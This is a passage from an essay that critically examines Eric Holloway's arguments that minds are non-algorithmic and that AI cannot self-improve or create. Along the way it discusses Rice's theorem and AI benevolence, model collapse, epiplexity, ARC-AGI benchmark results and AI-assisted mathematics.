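Holloway's version has the advantage that evidence could bear on it, because he claims that people are better across a range of cases, not that a person can outdo each machine on a sentence built to defeat it. But he needs a comparable assurance that people are reliable, because a partial oracle has to be right about the questions it answers. A critic also raised the lookup-table objection against Lucas, noting that a machine could reproduce any person's finite output. Lucas replied that the issue is what a living person *could* still do. Holloway could say the same, but then the record of what people have done can't settle the matter.

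In a 2012 talk, *The Problem of Modelling the Mathematical Mind*, Penrose described a "cautious oracle", a more human version of Turing's oracle, and argued that even this fails to capture human understanding.

### Two computational views of the mind

Winston Ewert, who helped devise algorithmic specified complexity and belongs to the same movement as Holloway, disagrees with him. Ewert holds that computation can't explain consciousness, but human problem-solving seems to him like a very sophisticated algorithm. In Intelligent Design the Future's *Why AI and Darwinian Theory Share the Same Computational Limits* (2026), a rebroadcast interview, he calls people "partial halting detectors" who, like an algorithm, can settle only some cases. His example is the busy beaver game, in which players look for the largest number that a program of a given length can describe. People have found the answer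 for very short programs but get stuck as the programs grow. Ewert thinks his colleagues mistakenly compare people with existing algorithms rather than with all possible ones.

In *Programmer*, an excerpt from his 2023 book chapter, Ewert places the non-computational element in the mind's origin. He argues that no halting detector can verify itself or a stronger one without producing Turing's contradiction, so an accurate detector can come only from a more powerful one. In his view, the human mind must therefore have come from a greater intelligence, and the chain must end in one that is not an algorithm. He concludes that AI will come closer to human ability but never match it.

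The weak step is from verifying a detector to producing one. Let D be a detector that is never wrong but sometimes gives no answer. Let g be a program that runs D on g, does the opposite of any verdict, and loops forever if there is none. D can't give a verdict on g, since either one would be wrong, so g runs forever. Adding "g runs forever" to D's answers gives a stronger detector that is also never wrong. A simple program can build this detector from D, even though it can't prove that D is never wrong. Ewert himself says that any detector can be extended this way, by adding patterns.

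William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, doesn't think the mind needs a non-computational element at either point, with a possible exception for conscious experience. In *Will AI Succeed?* (2022), he says a proof against AI would have to define an essential part of cognition precisely and show that no program can compute it, as Turing did for the halting problem. He knows of no generally accepted proof of this kind, and he repeated this judgement in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026). Holloway has a precisely defined task that no program can perform, but he hasn't shown that people perform it.

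Rapaport adds that AI only has to reproduce the *results* of thought. Even if mathematicians rely on some non-algorithmic intuition, a program might reach the same theorems by another method. This doesn't prove that the mind is a program, and Rapaport claims only that there is no known logical reason why AI can't succeed. He thinks "cognition" is too vague for a mathematical proof in either direction.

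### The Terminator test

In September 2021 Holloway proposed a safety test based on the supposed difference between minds and programs. His article *Move Over Turing and Lovelace* calls for a "Terminator test" to tell human beings from an all-powerful AI in disguise. He wrote that mistaking a machine for a person could be fatal, while the opposite mistake would be tolerable. Machines can learn to imitate outward appearances, so he wanted to base the test on the fundamental limits of computers, such as the halting problem. Such a test faces the difficulty already described, because a program that has the answers will pass any fixed list of questions.

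Holloway thought the test was necessary because nobody can guarantee that an AI will be friendly. He cited Rice's theorem, which covers properties that some programs have and others lack, and that depend on what a program does rather than how its code is written. No program can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. He argued that benevolence is such a property, "which means we cannot guarantee benevolent AIs".

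The theorem follows from the halting problem. For any program p, one can write a new program that runs p in isolation, where p can do no damage, and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm if and only if p halts. A perfect test for harmful programs would therefore solve the halting problem.

But this rules out only a test that works for *every* program. As CSER observed, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is quite predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers who want a guarantee can design a program and its proof together instead of trying to verify arbitrary code, and they have already verified that an operating system correctly implements its specification. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024)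 accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs meet a given standard, but they show that developers can build infinitely many provably aligned systems by combining operations already proved safe.

This is much harder to do for a powerful AI than for an operating system. Nobody has a mathematical definition of benevolence to use in a proof, and developers train today's large models on data instead of deriving them from a specification. CSER grants that complex programs can have consequences that nobody foresees in practice. Holloway may well be right that no one can now guarantee a benevolent AI, but Rice's theorem is not the reason.

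## The arguments against self-improving AI and creative language models (2019 to 2026)

Holloway has another argument against advanced AI, which relies on Shannon's theory of information and doesn't require minds to be halting oracles. He has used it against programs that improve themselves without limit and against language models that seem to have new ideas.

### Peak AI

In January 2019, in Mind Matters' *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?*, Holloway took on the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects AI to reach human level, keep improving itself and transform human life. Kurzweil calls this the Singularity. Holloway compared the forecast to driving from Maryland towards Britain, which goes well until you reach the Atlantic. He argued that there is no road to runaway improvement either:

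1. Recent gains in AI came mostly from faster processors and more data, while the basic techniques date from the 1960s to the 1980s.
2. By the data processing inequality, processing a dataset can't increase the information it carries about something else. AI is a form of processing, so more information requires more data.
3. Even with unlimited data, a program can use only as much as its processors can handle.
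4. Processors improve through Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, and transistors can't shrink forever.
5. So AI will reach "peak AI", after which further improvement isn't worth the investment.

The theorem in step 2 is correct, but it only limits how much information anyone could extract from a dataset, and real programs usually extract much less. Suppose a set of medical scans contains enough information to identify 95 per cent of tumours, and the best program finds 70 per cent. A better program could reach 95 per cent using the same scans. A program that can order another scan could also exceed that limit, as natural selection does.

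Step 4 is wrong because the amount of computing doesn't depend only on the size of transistors. Companies can also buy more chips or design better ones, and Holloway credited much of AI's progress to the graphics processor, which is designed to perform one operation on many pieces of data at once. Step 1 was already out of date in 2019. In the 2025 podcast, Marks traced today's chatbots to *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper.

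Holloway is right that nothing physical improves exponentially forever. But we can't tell from this where improvement will stop, and it could stop far above human ability. He thought the peak might come "perhaps soon", but it hadn't come by the end of 2026.

### An inequality for language models

In 2023, Holloway offered a shorter argument that doesn't mention processors. Let D be the dataset, T the training algorithm and G the process by which the trained model generates text. Since applying a function to a random variable never increases its entropy,

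H(G(T(D))) ≤ H(T(D)) ≤ H(D).

He concluded that AI never creates new information and will always be in debt to the people who wrote its training data.

If there are four equally likely datasets, H(D) is 2 bits. If training produces the same model from two of them and a different model from each of the other two, the three models have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and H(T(D)) is 1.5 bits. The inequality holds because a function can merge possibilities but can't split one into several.

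The inequality covers only deterministic functions, but chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. If G also uses ten coin flips, its output can have up to 11.5 bits of entropy, well above the 2 bits in D. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that in practice the random choices come from a pseudorandom generator, which is deterministic. The generator's starting number, or seed, is then another input. A seed of ten random bits again allows up to 11.5 bits, while a fixed seed adds no entropy. The user's prompt is also an input, and it needn't come from the training data.

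Holloway could fairly reply that coin flips aren't ideas. An article listed under his name at Mind Matters, *Does ChatGPT Pass the Creativity Test?*, makes this point, since nobody counts a new sequence of coin flips as creative. But coin flips have as much entropy as any binary sequence can, so entropy is the wrong measure of creativity. Even if a program can't increase entropy, that doesn't show that it hasn't created something.

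Factoring shows the same problem in reverse. The number 2,021 determines its factors, 43 and 47, so anyone who has the number already has, in Shannon's sense, all the information in its factors. Factoring a number hundreds of digits long can take an enormous amount of computing. That computation adds zero bits of entropy, but the factors can be valuable because they may let someone read encrypted messages.

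The inequality also doesn't separate people from machines. If a brain's output is a function of its starting state and everything it has sensed, the output has no more entropy than those inputs. This is true even if the mind is not an algorithm, as Holloway would argue, because the theorem holds for every function, including those that no program can compute. A halting oracle's answers, for example, have no more entropy than the questions it receives. The data processing inequality applies to oracles as well. Both minds and programs could get past these limits by using randomness or by learning from the world.

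### Information that takes work to find

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, yet the trained program plays better than any human and stores megabytes of information in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Finzi and colleagues argue that it clearly learned something, although Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity show little gain in information. Both measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out every consequence of the rules immediately.

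They propose a measure called epiplexity for observers with limited time. It is based on the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, among the models that can run within a given time budget. That description has two parts, the model itself and the details it fails to predict. The length of the first part is the epiplexity, or learnable structure, and the length of the second is the randomness that remains for an observer with that budget.

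To test the idea, they used rows of 64 cells, each either on or off, in which a rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They ran three such rules, all tiny programs, for 48 steps each from random starting rows, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Rule 15 makes a simple repeating pattern, which the models learned quickly, so it produced little of either quantity. The models made no progress on rule 30 because they could not distinguish its output from random data. They kept improving slowly on rule 54 as they learned more of its structure, and it produced a lot of epiplexity.

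This doesn't contradict Holloway's inequality, because Finzi and colleagues have changed the definition of information. Their definition is closer to what people mean when they say a mathematician or chess player has discovered something. But epiplexity measures how much structure a model takes in, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task, and one of their two methods for estimating it is a rule of thumb.

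A program can also gain information in Shannon's sense by running an experiment and recording the result. By contrast, when one program writes a proof and another verifies it, neither gains any information that the axioms didn't already determine, but the check turns a guess into a result that people can rely on.

### Lookup tables and model collapse

In the May 2025 podcast from Mind Matters, Holloway described ChatGPT as "a huge library of just lookup tables" that predicts one character after another. He compared it to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who doesn't understand Chinese answers Chinese messages by following rule books.

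A language model can't literally be a lookup table. Models typically work with pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces is common. A table with an entry for every sequence of just ten pieces would need about 10⁴⁷ entries, roughly one for every thousand atoms in the Earth. The model has to calculate its answers from far fewer stored numbers, including for sentences that nobody has written before. Searle's question about understanding still applies, as it would to any program.

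Marks said on the podcast that ChatGPT had perfectly solved a textbook problem from his graduate course. Holloway called this kind of success cheating, because the program calls on existing mathematical software and the solution may already be in its training data. That suspicion is reasonable for a textbook problem, but it can't explain the solution of a problem that nobody had solved before.

Holloway's main evidence was model collapse. He said that if AI models repeatedly train on content generated entirely by AI, they are "provably always going to go downhill", whichever models you use, until they produce repetition or gibberish. Human writers get better by reading each other, so he concluded that AI isn't creative in the way people are.

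Language models do degrade when they are trained on text generated by earlier models. Suppose a rare word makes up one in a thousand words of the original text, and each model generates only 1,000 words for its successor. The chance that the rare word never appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and once it has gone, later models have no way to learn it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found this kind of decay when they trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and then each new version on the previous one's output. But the decline was minor when they kept a tenth of the original text in the training data.

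Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two ways of using synthetic data (data generated by a model). Models got worse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but they avoided collapse when the output was added to the real data. Finzi and colleagues cite that work among their evidence that synthetic data can help. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, found that filtering can also prevent collapse, even if the checker that selects the better outputs is imperfect.

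AlphaZero is a counterexample to the claim that the choice of system doesn't matter. It trained only on its own games and kept improving, because the rules of chess determined who won. Holloway's closed loop removes every signal of that kind. The human writers he compares it with have editors, readers and lives outside their books, so only the people in his comparison have a source of correction.

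### The ARC puzzles

Holloway came closest to a real test in September 2024, when he argued in Mind Matters' *Is True Artificial Intelligence Possible?* that scientists could disprove "true AI" much as physicists disproved local realism, the idea that particles can't affect each other at a distance. John Bell had derived a limit that any such theory must obey, and experiments exceeded it. Holloway proposed treating the known limits on algorithms the same way and concluding that the mind isn't an algorithm if people exceed even one of them.

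Holloway's evidence came from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Holloway reported that people solved about 85 per cent of the puzzles and the best program 30 per cent. Since each puzzle requires a new principle, he modelled the solver as a halting oracle. He took people's consistent success as a strong sign that the human mind is non-algorithmic.

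The 30 per cent figure was already out of date. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reported in its newsletters that the record was 39 per cent in June 2024 and above 40 in July. More seriously, the argument has no equivalent of Bell's proof that local theories can't exceed a certain number. Nobody has proved that programs can't exceed 30 per cent on ARC, or 85, so the gap between people and programs showed only how good the programs of 2024 were.

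ARC Prize has since released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 has more difficult grid puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no stated rules or goal.

| Version | Human results | Early AI score | Best AI score by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 97% and 98% (two testers) | 39% (June 2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two testers solved each task | 24% (2025 competition) | 95.8% |
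| ARC-AGI-3 | People can complete every game | 0.51% (March 2026) | 81.2% with the standard setup, 100% with retained reasoning |

The human results for the first two versions come from the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Between two and ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 task, so the result doesn't mean that a typical person would solve them all. ARC Prize's *Results* lists several AI models at 98.5 per cent on the first version and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent on the second. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in the separate ARC-AGI-2 competition, which uses hidden tasks, rose from 24 per cent to 91.25 per cent in a year.

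Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on what the model can remember. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model saves, while an alternative setup preserves its reasoning from one move to the next. GPT-6.2 scores 70.3 per cent in the standard setup and 100 per cent in the alternative. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard ranking at 81.2 per cent. OpenAI defends the alternative in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), arguing that agents do best when they remember what they have done. The standard setup is useful for comparing companies' models, but the alternative is the fairer comparison for Holloway's question because a human player remembers the reasons for the last move.

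The way the models solved the games also bears on his claim that deriving a new principle takes an oracle. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. With its reasoning preserved, it scored 99.9 per cent and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions against the game and revise the program. In this setting, then, algorithms can derive a principle by guessing and checking.

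High ARC scores don't prove general intelligence. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes how developers tuned their systems to the test, and one observer doubted that a specialised ARC solver would be useful elsewhere. But Holloway's argument was about what any algorithm can do, including a program that people have carefully tuned.

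Holloway wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether the results would hold up, and they did not. Programs now solve the ARC puzzles consistently, and no program is a halting oracle, so solving the puzzles can't be a sign of one. Minds might still be halting oracles, but ARC is no longer evidence that they are.

### New mathematics and new code

In a 2019 Mind Matters article on whether AI must be possible, Holloway used Levin's law to predict that "no program can discover new mathematical truths outside the limits of its code". He thought human inventors had escaped that limit.

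Programs had a modest record in mathematics when he wrote that. In 2021 a neural network found counterexamples to five conjectures in graph theory. Mind Matters answered "Yes and no" to the question of whether it had done so without human help. The mathematician Adam Wagner had programmed the network to generate random examples, discard the worst and try again.

The results of 2026 are much harder to attribute to the programmer. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*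 that the counterexample is very quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. OpenAI also credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem about networks. Faisal mentions in his report on the ARC results that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

Whether this refutes Holloway depends on what "outside the limits of its code" means. If a truth is inside the limits whenever the program and its inputs lead to it, then everything a program proves is inside them by definition, and no discovery could count against his claim. But by that standard, human proofs would be nothing special either. If the claim is instead that programs find only what people have already put into them, it is testable and false. Holloway needs the first meaning to protect his claim about machines and the second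 to make human discoveries look remarkable.

Holloway also observed in 2019 that nobody had completely automated programming, which is still strictly true. Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, but its engineers still direct and review the work. Holloway's explanation, that programmers are halting oracles, is harder to defend now that a program does most of the work of choosing code that halts at a large software company.

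That company builds AI, so Claude is also helping to produce its own successors. This is still short of the runaway improvement Kurzweil described, because people set the goals and each round of progress may take more resources than the last. How far it goes will depend on the resources required and on how much of the remaining human work AI can take over. Shannon's inequalities don't determine either one.

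Holloway doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the 2026 results. On the podcast in 2025, he welcomed AI coding tools and predicted that they would let many more people become programmers.
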